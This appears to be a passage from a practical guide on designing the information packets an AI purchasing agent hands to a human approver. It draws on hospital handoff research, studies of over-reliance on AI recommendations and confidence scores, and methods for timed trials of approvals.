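In a request trial, the person gets the question and nothing else, and has to ask for each item. Psychologists who study choice have long used similar procedures, in which people uncover information one piece at a time. A version for purchase approvals could run as follows:

1. The team picks ten or so closed cases that the manager hasn't seen, including a few with a surprising right answer.
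2. It shows her only the question: "Approve this vendor, which left the preferred list, or send it back?"
3. She asks for anything she wants in her own words. A colleague with the case file reads out the answer, or tells her that nobody has it.
4. After each item she says which way she is leaning.
5. She stops when she is ready to decide, and the colleague records her answer.
6. If she missed an item that mattered in the real case, the colleague now reveals it and asks whether it changes her mind.

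For the chairs, she might first ask why the vendor left the list. She learns that it failed to renew an insurance certificate, and she leans toward sending the request back. She asks whether the vendor has a valid certificate now, and it does. She then asks about late deliveries and when the office needs the chairs, and approves the request. She never asks who requested the chairs or how much is left in the budget, although she listed both when the team asked her directly.

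Each request takes the decision-maker a little effort, so the trial records what information she is willing to work for. The order of her requests shows which items she wants first, and changes in which way she leans show which items affect the decision. The requests that nobody could answer show the team which data it is missing.

The team should judge the items by whether they led her to the right answer, not by how sure she was at the end, for the reason the handicappers illustrate. It also shouldn't use the trial to measure decision time, because asking for items aloud is slower than reading them, and saying which way she leans may make her more careful than usual.

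Small trials can miss rare needs. If an item matters in one case in ten, forty closed cases will almost certainly include at least one where it matters. If it matters in one case in a hundred, the chance is only about one in three. The manager also can't ask for something she doesn't know exists. The last step of the trial and the incidents from the critical decision interviews help with this.

### Turning vague rules into questions

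Interviews and trials often end with a rule such as "send back vendors that aren't on the list, unless there's a good reason". Neither the agent nor a new manager can apply that without knowing what counts as a good reason. Li and Zhao propose a way to find out by collecting the cases in which a rule failed. They call it O-I-B-A-R, for *open, is, but, action, result*. Applied to an invented purchasing rule, it goes like this:

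- **Open:** state a judgment that could turn out wrong, and where it applies. "For furniture under $5,000, send back any vendor that isn't on the preferred list."
- **Is:** say when it holds. It works when a preferred supplier has similar furniture in stock.
- **But:** recall a real case where it failed. A manager sent back an order for desks, the preferred supplier took three weeks, and six new employees had nowhere to sit.
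- **Compare the two.** The thing that changed was whether a preferred supplier could deliver before the company needed the furniture.
- **Turn that into a question for the next case.** "Can a preferred supplier deliver by the date the employee needs?" Li and Zhao call a question like this, whose answer is still unknown, a *suspension*.
- **Action and result:** get the answer, act on it, and see what happens. The result may confirm the rule, move a threshold, or reveal something that the rule doesn't cover yet.

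The failure has to be a concrete incident. "It doesn't work when no preferred supplier has stock" only reverses the condition, while the desk example introduced a new factor, the date. If several things changed at once, Li and Zhao advise splitting the incident until each comparison involves only one change. If nobody can recall a failure, the rule may be just a slogan or too broad to test.

A rule with only the positive condition also treats a condition known to be unmet the same as one whose status is unknown. If it's known that no preferred supplier can deliver in time, the usual rule doesn't apply, but if the delivery date is unknown, the agent should find it out.

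Li and Zhao conclude that an agent should hand a case to a person when it can't reliably establish a fact on which the decision depends. This rule is much clearer than "escalate complex cases", and it specifies what the person has to find out or judge. But it is too narrow to cover all handoffs, because it leaves out cases that need only the manager's authority.

#### How far anyone has tested it

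Li and Zhao report no test of whether the method improves decisions. Their short program checks only that their notation can distinguish an exception from an unknown. They acknowledge that the method's ingredients are old and that the critical decision method already starts from real incidents. Their proposed experiment would add the collected exceptions and questions to a copy of an organization's existing rules, then compare that copy with the original on ordinary cases, exceptions held back for testing, and cases with a key fact missing. They list results that would count against the method, such as independent analysts failing to agree on what changed between two cases.

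They do give a formula for when to stop collecting. If *T* cases in a row reveal no new factor, then with 95% confidence the chance that the next one will is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/*T*)

For 60 cases, that is about 4.9%. In a company that escalates 240 cases a day, nearly twelve a day could still depend on something the team has never considered. The formula also assumes that the cases are a random sample, that the kinds of purchases aren't changing, and that people report failures.

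The last assumption is the weakest, because a file of past mistakes with names attached gives managers a reason to keep quiet. The team will then hear of fewer exceptions and conclude that its rules are complete. Li and Zhao suggest considering whether the records need names and whether to keep the records separate from performance reviews. They leave open how to do this without losing accountability.

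### Cutting the list to ninety seconds

The team now has a list of items from the interviews, the logs and the trials. For the chairs, the manager has to read the list and answer within ninety seconds, the time the workload allows for each case when the agent covers all the company's offices. If the manager needs thirty seconds to decide and answer, sixty are left for reading. All the entries below are invented.

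| Item | Sub-question | Can it change the decision? | Source | How fresh | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the vendor left the list, and whether that is fixed | Is there still a problem? | Yes | Purchasing's vendor file | Checked at escalation | 15 s |
| Late and faulty orders in the past year | Will usable chairs arrive on time? | Yes | Warehouse receiving log | Up to yesterday | 10 s |
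| Date the office needs the chairs | Can it wait? | Yes | The employee | Confirmed for this request | 5 s |
| Best offer from a preferred supplier, with delivery date | What is the alternative? | Yes | Suppliers' live price lists | Today | 15 s |
| When the quote expires, and the cost if it does | What does sending it back cost? | Yes | The quote | Latest version | 5 s |
| Return terms | Can the company undo it? | Yes, if the vendor looks doubtful | The vendor's terms | Version attached to the quote | 10 s |
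| *Cut:* policy rules that the request passed | Does policy allow it? | No, the agent has settled it | Policy table | Current version | 20 s |
| *Cut:* comparison with past prices | Is the price fair? | No, the agent checks it against a limit | Past quotes | Past 90 days | 20 s |
| *Cut:* similar approvals by other managers | What did others do? | Rarely | Approval records | Past year | 25 s |
| *Cut:* vendor's company profile | Who are they? | No | Vendor's website | Any | 30 s |

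The full list takes 155 seconds to read, and the six items left after the cuts take 60. Two of those cuts depend on the agent being right about policy and price. An item that can't change this decision may still belong in the audit record.

"Can it change the decision?" is a yes-or-no question, and a team with too many yeses needs to rank them. One way is to estimate what each item saves per second of reading:

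value per second = (share of cases it corrects − share it spoils) × cost of a mistake ÷ reading time

Suppose that in trials, showing the delivery record changes a wrong answer to a right one in 6% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 1%. If a mistake costs $300, the record is worth $15 per case, or $1.50 for each of the ten seconds it takes to read. If showing similar approvals corrects 2% of answers and spoils 1%, they are worth $3 per case, or 12 cents a second. These estimates are a better basis than a vote for deciding which items to cut, though they will be rough, and an item's value depends on what else the manager has already seen. For example, the return terms matter less once she knows that the vendor is never late.

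The source column takes longer to fill in than it looks. AI Engineer recommends finding the authoritative system for each fact, because two systems can use the same word for different things. In the accounts software, "active" may mean only that the company can pay a vendor, while in purchasing it may mean that the vendor is on the preferred list. If the vendor was not on that list, an agent that copied the status from accounts would still tell the manager that nothing was wrong.

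How recent an item must be depends on how quickly it changes and what harm an outdated value could do. Last month's return terms are probably fine unless the vendor has revised them. Last month's stock figure for a preferred supplier is useless, and the manager couldn't tell it was old unless it came with a date.

### When reviewers disagree

Another manager may want a different list. If three managers each ask for six items and have only three in common, the combined list has twelve items and takes two minutes to read at ten seconds each. Showing everyone the combined list therefore doesn't solve the problem. A majority vote doesn't either, since two managers can share a bad habit.

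The team can have the managers decide the same closed cases separately, and give each manager a few cases twice, some weeks apart. A manager who contradicts herself may have no settled reason for either answer. The handicappers' results suggest that fewer items of information might help her.

If each manager decides consistently but they disagree with one another, the team should ask each of them why. One manager may know something the others don't, such as that the vendor has changed owners, and then everyone should get that fact. They may disagree about what a fact predicts, such as whether late deliveries go with faulty goods, and the company can check that against past orders. Or they may want different things, as when one would pay $300 more to have the chairs this week and another would rather wait. More information won't resolve that, so whoever owns the spending policy has to choose,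 and the choice becomes part of the rule.

If managers don't know why they differ, the team can infer the reasons. Researchers do this with doctors by writing cases that vary several items at once, collecting each doctor's judgments, and fitting a regression, a formula that estimates how much weight the doctor gave each item. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a plan for one such study, notes that the formula predicts the judgments well but doesn't necessarily describe what a doctor was thinking. The plan also includes comparing the weights with what predicts the outcome, which shows whether a doctor relies on something irrelevant.

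In the study of back pain, the researchers looked for groups of doctors who weighted the information differently. They found only one group for judgments of severity, so a single list of information could have served all the doctors for that judgment. The formulas explained 78% of the variation in the average doctor's judgments of severity and 71% for future disability, so the doctors were less consistent, or harder to describe with a formula, when they had to predict. To fit such formulas with six items of information, a company would need perhaps thirty written cases per manager, which is worthwhile only for a decision that comes up often.

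If two managers disagree about whether speed is worth $300, a closed case that depends on that question has no right answer until the policy's owner settles it. The team should keep the case out of accuracy tests until then.

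## What the handoff packet says, and in what order

The six items left on the list take the manager a minute to read, but they cover only the vendor, the chairs and the alternative. She also needs to know what the company is asking her, when she has to answer, and what happens if she doesn't. A packet adds these and presents everything in the same order every time, so that after a few cases she knows where to look.

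### The parts of a packet

The question goes first because it changes how the manager reads the rest. "Two of its last nine orders came late" seems irrelevant to a manager who thinks she is checking the price. The agent should always use the question's wording from the company's list of decisions. If it rewrites the question for each case, she may approve something slightly different from what the company intended.

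The response window and the default action come next, so she can decide whether to read on now or finish something else first. A clock time such as "answer by 4:30 pm" stays correct while the message waits in her inbox, but "3.5 hours left" doesn't.

The reason for the escalation comes next and determines what kind of work she has to do. If the agent lacks authority, the request may be sound, and she only has to agree or refuse. If the agent couldn't confirm a delivery date, she has to find the date or decide without it.

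The packet needs to include each option's consequences, including whether the company can reverse it. It should also give the same kinds of details for each option. If one has only a price and the other only a delivery date, she can't compare them.

Each failed check needs its own sentence, while the passed checks can share a line. Checks that the agent didn't make also need a line. They are easy to leave out because a log of the agent's work contains only what it did, and a manager who sees no mention of stock will probably assume that the vendor has the chairs. The agent can list them only if the team has written down which checks each type of decision requires. It can then mark each check as passed, failed or not done, with "not done" including any check that it tried but couldn't finish.

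The packet gives the source of each piece of evidence in a few words, such as "warehouse log, up to yesterday". Promises should look different from records. A vendor's delivery date is only a promise, even if the agent copied it correctly.

The recommendation, if there is one, goes after the evidence. A link to the full record comes last. Managers should rarely need it, so if they open it often, the packet is probably missing something.

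This order is a judgment about how people read. No published comparison of different orders has turned up.

### Two packets for the same chairs

The easiest packet to build is a summary of the agent's run, in the order things happened. For the chairs, it might read as follows (all details in both packets are invented):

> An employee submitted a request at 12:40 pm for office chairs costing $3,200. I confirmed that the purchasing policy permits the purchase and that the amount falls in the manager's approval tier. I compared the price with quotes from the past 90 days and found it reasonable. The vendor isn't currently on the preferred list, but the company has ordered from it before and most orders arrived without problems. The vendor's website describes it as a family business with 30 years of experience in office furniture. A preferred supplier offers similar chairs at a slightly lower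 price but with a longer delivery time. The employee needs the chairs soon, and the quote is time-limited. The request looks reasonable, and I recommend approval (92% confidence).

The middle column below is a packet for the same request, built from the table of what the manager needs. The last column has whatever the summary includes on the same point.

| Part | Packet built from her needs | In the summary |
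|---|---|---|
| Question | Approve this vendor, which left the preferred list, or send the request back? (Or neither, because...) $3,200 of office chairs. | "How you would like to proceed" |
| Response window | Answer by 4:30 pm. Your deputy gets this at 3:30 pm. | "Time-limited" |
| Default action | With no answer, the quote lapses and the same chairs cost $400 more next week. | Missing |
| Reason for escalation | Only the budget holder can approve a vendor off the list. | Only the approval tier |
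| If you approve | Chairs due on the 6th. Canceling is free until they ship. After that, returns cost $480. | Missing |
| If you send it back | A preferred supplier charges $300 less but delivers on the 23rd. New staff start on the 14th. | "Slightly lower price", "longer delivery time", "soon" |
| Failed | Preferred list: the vendor's insurance certificate ran out in March. It has a valid one now (vendor file, 12:55 pm today). | Off the list, with no reason |
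| Passed | Policy, price, budget. | Two full sentences on policy and price |
| Not checked | Whether the vendor has the chairs in stock. The 6th is its own estimate. | Missing |
| Evidence | Two of its last nine orders came late, by 2 and 9 days. None was faulty (warehouse log, up to yesterday). | "Most orders arrived without problems" |
| Recommendation | None. | Approve, 92% confident |
| Full record | Link to the request, quote and messages. | Missing |

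The packet has about 150 words and the summary about 130, so they take roughly the same time to read. Nothing in the summary is false, and "Most orders arrived without problems" is a fair description of seven orders out of nine. But only the packet lets her work out that if these chairs come nine days late, they will arrive on the 15th, a day after the new staff. The summary also has "slightly", "longer" and "soon" where she needs a price and two dates.

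The manager might approve the chairs with either packet, but with the summary she would be relying on the agent's opinion. From the other packet, she would know that she is accepting some risk of a late delivery to avoid the preferred supplier, which is certain to be late.

A summary can include things nobody planned for. If the vendor wrote in its last email that it was closing its warehouse, a packet with fixed fields might have nowhere to put that, though adding a line for anything unusual would help. A chronological summary also suits a takeover better than an approval, because someone who inherits a dispute with a vendor has to know who promised what, and when.

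### What hospitals found when they structured handoffs

The best evidence that structure helps comes from hospitals, where doctors and nurses hand over patients at the end of every shift. I-PASS, a format for these handoffs, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (with plans for what might go wrong) and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

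Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the US and Canada. They counted medical errors for six months before each hospital introduced I-PASS, and for six months afterwards at the same time of year. Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The doctors passed on more of the essential information, but spoken handoffs took almost the same time, 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before.

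The study had no control group, so something other than I-PASS may have caused the fall in errors. That is less likely because the hospitals started in three waves, so a single event can't easily explain the results, and because the rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed. However, the nurses who looked for errors knew whether I-PASS had started, although the doctors who classified the errors didn't. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Without the hospital where they fell most, the overall reduction would be about 17%. Medication errors, which made up half of all errors at the start, didn't change significantly.

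Besides introducing the format, the hospitals gave trainees a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, had senior doctors watch handoffs and give feedback, and put up posters promoting the program. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which parts mattered most.

#### Reviews of I-PASS and SBAR

McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025), in *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*, looked for evidence on twelve handoff tools and found more than one study for only two of them. They have moderate confidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm, but nearly all of the evidence comes from its developers, and neither of the two randomized trials found a significant effect on patients' outcomes. Those trials measured outcomes such as deaths and length of stay, which are less sensitive to better handoffs than error counts are.

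Improvements in handoff quality can last without any visible effect on patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analyzed 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine elements were still better 18 months after the program began. Readmission rates did not change significantly.

The other tool is SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). Nurses use it most, often when phoning a doctor about a patient who is getting worse. Müller, Jürgens and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety*, found 11 studies, five of which reported significantly better patient outcomes. The quality of that evidence was low, and McCarthy and colleagues still rate it that way. They also describe a review by Lo and others, in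 which staff learned to follow SBAR much more closely in classrooms but only somewhat more closely on real wards.

A German trial in that 2025 review most closely resembles giving someone a form on a screen. With only brief instructions, doctors in seven intensive care wards used an extended SBAR checklist on a tablet during some periods and a checklist about unrelated matters, such as insurance, during others. Over 1,038 admissions, the SBAR checklist made no significant difference to deaths, length of stay or readmissions. Like the I-PASS trials, this one could have missed a smaller benefit, but a company that changes only the layout of its approval screen shouldn't expect the results Starmer and colleagues found.

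#### What carries over to an agent's packet

Much of I-PASS has a counterpart in the packet for the chairs. Illness severity corresponds to the deadline and the consequences of missing it, the action list to the options, and the contingency plans to the default action. A fixed set of headings should also help in both, because a gap under a heading is easier to notice than a fact missing from a paragraph.

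But the doctor who is leaving has examined the patient, and the doctor who is arriving can ask her what she is worried about. The manager gets a message from software that has only records of the chairs, and she may read it hours later. A tired doctor might leave a heading blank, whereas a language model may fill it with something plausible, so a full packet is weaker evidence of a careful check when a model wrote it. The arriving doctor also takes on the patient for a whole shift and will see how the patient responds, while the manager makes one decision and may never hear how it turned out.

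The hospital studies also don't show whether an agent should give its own opinion. SBAR ends with a recommendation and I-PASS has no separate place for one, but the studies tested each format as a whole.

### Whether to recommend at all

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) measured how a recommendation can help people when it is right and mislead them when it is wrong. In the study, 199 online workers saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three meals out of four. Some participants had no AI, some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some used a version meant to make them think first. The figures below are the average shares of meals in which people picked the right ingredient to replace.

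| What people saw | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion with a step to make them think | 57% | 27% |

The AI's suggestion improved results overall, but people who saw it right away missed almost all of the AI's mistakes. People working without the suggestion caught half of those mistakes.

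These averages give a rough estimate of how often the AI has to be right for its suggestions to help. In meals that the AI got right, people who saw the suggestion immediately must have been correct about 72% of the time, compared with 40% for people without it. Seeing the suggestion raised accuracy by 32 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 41 when the AI was wrong, so it helped on balance if the AI was right more than about 56% of the time. If following a wrong suggestion is five times as harmful as any other mistake, that threshold rises to about 90%, because people who saw the suggestion immediately followed it in 64% of the meals where it was wrong. Both thresholds assume that people would follow a better or worse AI just as readily.

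The experiment doesn't quite match the company's choice, though, because people without the AI also didn't see its list of ingredients or its facts about each replacement. A packet could leave out the recommendation and keep the evidence, an option Buçinca and colleagues didn't test.

For the chairs, leaving out the recommendation seems right. The facts are on the screen, and the manager only has to decide whether the company would rather pay $300 more or have new staff without chairs for nine days. The agent has no basis for an opinion on that unless the policy covers it. But if the agent has found that the vendor's bank details changed yesterday, it should recommend holding the order and explain why, even if that influences the manager. A team could therefore allow a recommendation only where the agent can name a fact that settles the question.

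Where the decision affects a person's job or credit, the SCHUFA ruling is another reason for caution about recommendations that reviewers nearly always follow.

### Confidence scores

Oduya's packet and the summary for the chairs both have a confidence score next to the recommendation. An accurate score can still be useless. Suppose two agents each judge 90 of 100 vendors correctly (invented figures). One gives 90% confidence every time. The other gives 97% for 80 of the vendors and 62% for the remaining 20, and is right that often in each group. Both agents' scores are accurate, but only the second agent's scores show the manager where to spend her time, because about eight of its ten mistakes are among the 20 vendors with low scores.

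*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones *metacognitive sensitivity*, and shows that an AI with more of it can help people make better decisions. Before displaying a score, a team should therefore check on closed cases whether the score is lower when the agent is wrong. This check is needed because researchers are still working out how best to estimate a language model's confidence.

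Even a good confidence score may affect people's decisions unevenly. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), participants agreed with the AI less and took longer when its confidence was low. When its confidence was high, how often they agreed didn't change significantly, but their performance was slightly worse, perhaps because they relied too much on an AI that was right about 80% of the time. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI, found that the AI's confidence didn't strongly predict whether they switched their answers.

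Together, these results support showing a warning when confidence is low rather than a percentage on every packet. Managers will soon learn that no warning means high confidence, so the warning has to be reliable. It is also more helpful if it includes the cause, because a manager can act on "The vendor hasn't confirmed stock," whereas "62%" would only make her uneasy.

### Explanations

In the meal experiment, people missed nearly all of the AI's wrong suggestions, even though every suggestion came with an explanation. Many researchers had expected explanations to reduce over-reliance by letting people see where the AI had gone wrong.

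Newer studies have mixed results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then an explanation. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate than the prediction alone had. The odds that people adopted a recommendation contradicting their own answer fell by about 42% for each extra point of initial confidence. Given the same packet, an experienced manager may therefore ignore good advice while a new one accepts bad advice.

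*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, and no explanation. People in all three groups reported similar confidence and similar reliance on the AI, though their reports may not match what they did.

The clearest recent result in favor of explanations comes from *AI, Take the Wheel*, where explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and others as showing that explanations help when they reveal where and why an AI might fail.

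The difference may be whether the reader can check the explanation against something. In the meal experiment, the AI made mistakes because it misread the picture, but the explanation covered only how good each replacement was, so someone could read all of it and learn nothing about the ingredient the AI had missed. "This vendor is generally reliable" has the same weakness. "Two of its last nine orders came late, by 2 and 9 days" is short enough to check and could count against the agent's recommendation. A packet that contains the evidence and a line on what the agent didn't check may need no other explanation.

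### Making the manager think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes someone think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation. One example is requiring a doctor to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues tried three ways of showing the AI's suggestion. People had to click a button to see it, choose for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. When the AI was wrong, people in these groups picked the right ingredient in 27% of meals, up from 8%, and followed the AI's mistake in 48%, down from 64%. They still did worse on those meals than people who had no AI.

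Forcing didn't improve results over all the meals, apparently because two effects canceled out. On average, people caught more of the AI's mistakes but seem to have accepted slightly fewer of its correct suggestions (about 67%, compared with 72%). If the same pattern held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy slightly, from about 66% to 63%. Differences this small could be due to chance. Still, forcing makes the most sense where the AI is often wrong or where its mistakes are serious.

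People also found the forcing versions more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best in the versions they liked and trusted least, so a company that lets its managers vote for the packet they find most pleasant could end up with the one that makes them miss the most AI mistakes. People who enjoy hard thinking improved on the whole task, while the others got better at finding the ingredient but not significantly better at replacing it.

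Forcing may also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. A manager who has to click through the same prompt sixty times in a morning will probably stop reading it.

The three versions didn't differ significantly in the experiment, but they would take very different amounts of the managers' time. A 30-second wait on all 240 cases would take two of their six hours, unless they read the evidence while waiting. If they had to answer before seeing the recommendation, they would have to decide each case twice. A button that reveals the recommendation below the evidence takes a second or two, so it is the sensible one to try first. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strongest forms for the small share of cases where they are likely to change the result.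 For the company, those might be the cases where the agent is least confident about the vendor.

### Checking that she has understood

I-PASS ends with the receiver repeating the main points back, and commercial agent products don't seem to have an equivalent. Zhu and colleagues looked at the documentation for three of them. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes a human representative the conversation history and relevant variables, Intercom's Fin can add a summary written by AI, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole exchange in one email thread. None of the documentation describes a check that the recipient has understood the case. A company that uses one of these standard handoffs will start with a transcript or a summary, something like the first packet for the chairs.

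Zhu and colleagues propose a "tested handover", in which the people taking over explain what they are responsible for, apply what they have learned, and identify what is still unresolved. They intend it for teams taking over complex work, and they haven't tested the method. It would suit a manager who is taking over a dispute with a vendor, because she could lose hours to a misunderstanding.

A ninety-second approval needs a much shorter check. The screen could ask the manager to tap the fact that settled the decision. At five seconds each, asking about all 240 cases would take 20 minutes a day, and asking about one in ten would take two. For the chairs, an answer of "the price" would be a warning sign, since she approved the more expensive vendor. A right answer would be weaker evidence, because a manager can learn which button to tap, and Zhu and colleagues caution that even a successful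 readback doesn't establish full understanding.

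## Testing the packet against the clock before building

The packet for the chairs rests on guesses about what a manager will read and how fast. A team can test those guesses before it has an agent by writing packets by hand from closed cases and timing managers as they decide each one. If ninety seconds turns out to be too short, the company has lost only a few days of writing.

### Packets that a person writes

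In a *Wizard of Oz* test, people use what looks like a working system while a person behind the scenes produces its output. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) traces the method to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal tested the idea of a self-service airline ticket kiosk. In *User-Driven Research of Medical Note Generation Software* (2022), clinicians held mock consultations with an actor while software appeared to write their notes. Another clinician was listening and entering the notes one sentence at a time. Purchase approvals are easier to fake because nobody has to write anything during the test.

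In *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization* (2022), researchers wrote the "AI" text themselves to study what users needed without a model's limits interfering. They acknowledged that a real model's text might differ in quality and style. A real model's text might also be wrong about the situation. In the live sessions described in *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* (2025), a real model often misjudged what the user was doing and sent irrelevant messages.

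A good result with handwritten packets shows only that the packet works if the agent can fill it properly. A bad result is more conclusive, because a model that fills the same packet less well is unlikely to do better.

The writer should use only what the company had on record when the case came up, so the warehouse log has to stop on that day. It also helps if the writer doesn't know how the purchase turned out, because otherwise the wording could hint at the answer. A colleague who knows the outcome can add the recommendations afterwards, including the wrong ones.

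### A trial in trauma care

In the published study closest to this method, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a display to help emergency teams decide whether a badly injured child needs a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They simulated the AI, which let them control its mistakes.

The researchers began with a survey at Children's National Hospital in Washington, which 19 of 79 physicians answered. Of those who answered, 89% wanted the display to recommend interventions, and 79% wanted it to show the patient's probability of needing one. Only 16% wanted to know how well the model performed. In the later experiment, however, some clinicians distrusted the recommendations because nobody had told them how the system was trained, a problem that would have been hard to predict from the survey.

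In half-hour interviews that followed, nine emergency physicians described how they decide, sketched their own displays and then reacted to mock-ups. Six preferred versions that highlighted abnormal readings and changes over time. One said that "medium risk" would not make clear whether the system was recommending the intervention.

#### The cases and the clock

The researchers wanted to test cases where help could make a difference, so they used statistical models to find 28 borderline cases from the past five years. Whether a patient had received blood didn't always show whether they had needed it, because doctors often give blood unnecessarily and some patients die before they get it. Two physicians therefore independently judged whether each patient had needed blood. The researchers dropped four cases on which the physicians disagreed and chose 12 of the remaining 24.

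Thirty-five clinicians from six health systems took part. In each case they heard a spoken report lasting about 90 seconds and had to answer no later than 30 seconds after it ended. They judged three cases without support, three with a display that collected information as it came in, and six with the same display plus recommendations at the end. Nine of the 12 recommendations each person received were right, and three were deliberately wrong. The researchers told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

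#### What helped

Mastrianni and colleagues analyzed 816 decisions after excluding one person who had trouble with the videos. Without support, clinicians decided correctly just over half the time. The table uses ratios to compare the odds of a correct decision, which are the number of correct decisions divided by the number of wrong ones. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
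|---|---|---|
| Information alone, against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations, against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the display with recommendations was significantly better than no support. Its odds ratio was 2.23 on borderline decisions alone. But as the last row shows, the experiment didn't establish that adding recommendations to the information helps.

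It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from the recommendations. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. Clinicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a correct recommendation in only 15 decisions. Whether the recommendation was right had no detectable effect on clinicians' accuracy, but only 102 recommendations were wrong, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

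A trial that records only final answers can overcount over-reliance. Clinicians gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong recommendation 34 times, but in 26 of those cases they had already chosen that answer before the recommendation appeared.

Neither display made people slower, but everyone had the same time limit, and it ran out in only eight of the 816 decisions. People gave about half of their first answers before the report had reached the physical examination findings. The result is reassuring about these displays, but it provides little evidence about how much time a decision needs.

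Clinicians in an online experiment also have nothing else to look at. *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* examined a different system in 30 real trauma cases. The team neither carried out nor discussed 47% of its 74 recommendations. About 16% were inappropriate for the situation, so ignoring them wasn't always a mistake. A trial can show whether managers decide well when they read the packet, but not whether they will read it on a busy morning.

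### Setting up the purchase trial

In the invented company, four managers each judge the same 60 closed cases. The packet for the chairs has no recommendation, but the company is considering allowing recommendations for other purchases, so every packet in the trial includes one. The recommendation is wrong in 15 of the 60 cases.

Half the test cases are ordinary and half are borderline, such as those on which two managers disagreed before the policy's owner settled the answer. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that people could often rely on recommendations appropriately in easy decisions but relied on them far too much in difficult ones. A trial with only easy purchases such as keyboards and repeat orders would therefore make the packet look safer than it is.

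In the test, a quarter of the recommendations are wrong. The company expects its agent to be wrong only a tenth of the time, but at that rate each manager would see just six mistakes. The team should plant mistakes an agent could plausibly make and note which ones a manager can catch from the packet. If the agent recommends a vendor that can't deliver before the new staff start, the manager can see the conflict, but she can catch an old stock figure only from the date beside it.

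In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 159 people solve logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to sick aliens. They made the first two recommendations correct because early mistakes can put people off a system. They found that people who had worked with a timer kept up their faster pace after it was gone, so if the company wants some untimed decisions for comparison, it should collect them first.

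#### Setting the clock

Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in clinics usually comes from the number of cases. The company can reproduce that pressure instead of putting a countdown on each case, which would be simple but less realistic. On a normal day, each manager handles 60 cases in two hours, so the company gives her 60 packets and two hours, and asks her to aim for 90 minutes. She can then spend three minutes on a difficult vendor and 20 seconds on a keyboard, while the software records her time on each packet.

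#### Varying the items

To find out whether an item belongs in the packet, the team can first run a smaller round with two versions, one with the item and one without. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a good design for this. Fifteen readers each judged nine of 45 cases, three with no AI and three with each of two AI systems. Every case appeared once under each condition, always with a different reader, so nobody saw a case twice and no condition had easier cases than another. For purchases, two managers could judge a case with the vendor's delivery record and the other two without it.

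#### What to record

After each case, the team pauses the clock and asks, "What did you look for and not find?" This is the easiest way to learn what the packet is missing. The reply, together with the person's decision and the time it took, shows whether a slow decision came from hard thinking or from searching for something that wasn't there.

*QICOM* (2026), which covers software for judging medical images, describes a plan with two practice presentations and four hidden repeats among 24 cases. The repeats show whether a person gives the same answer twice. *QICOM* also advises deciding beforehand how to count skipped answers. In the purchase trial, a case that a manager doesn't reach should get the default action, as it would in use.

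The participants should be the managers who will do the job. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, when the AI gave a wrong label, tutors got 66% of the questions wrong and online workers got 76% wrong. Both groups did better on these questions without AI suggestions. Colleagues from another department would be easier to recruit, but they might trust the packet more than the managers would.

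### What 240 judgments can decide

Suppose the managers get 216 of the 240 decisions right (90%), and catch 42 of the 60 wrong recommendations (70%). The usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of judgments. The margin is about 4 points for overall accuracy and about 12 for wrong recommendations caught. The true catch rate could therefore be anywhere from 58% to 82%.

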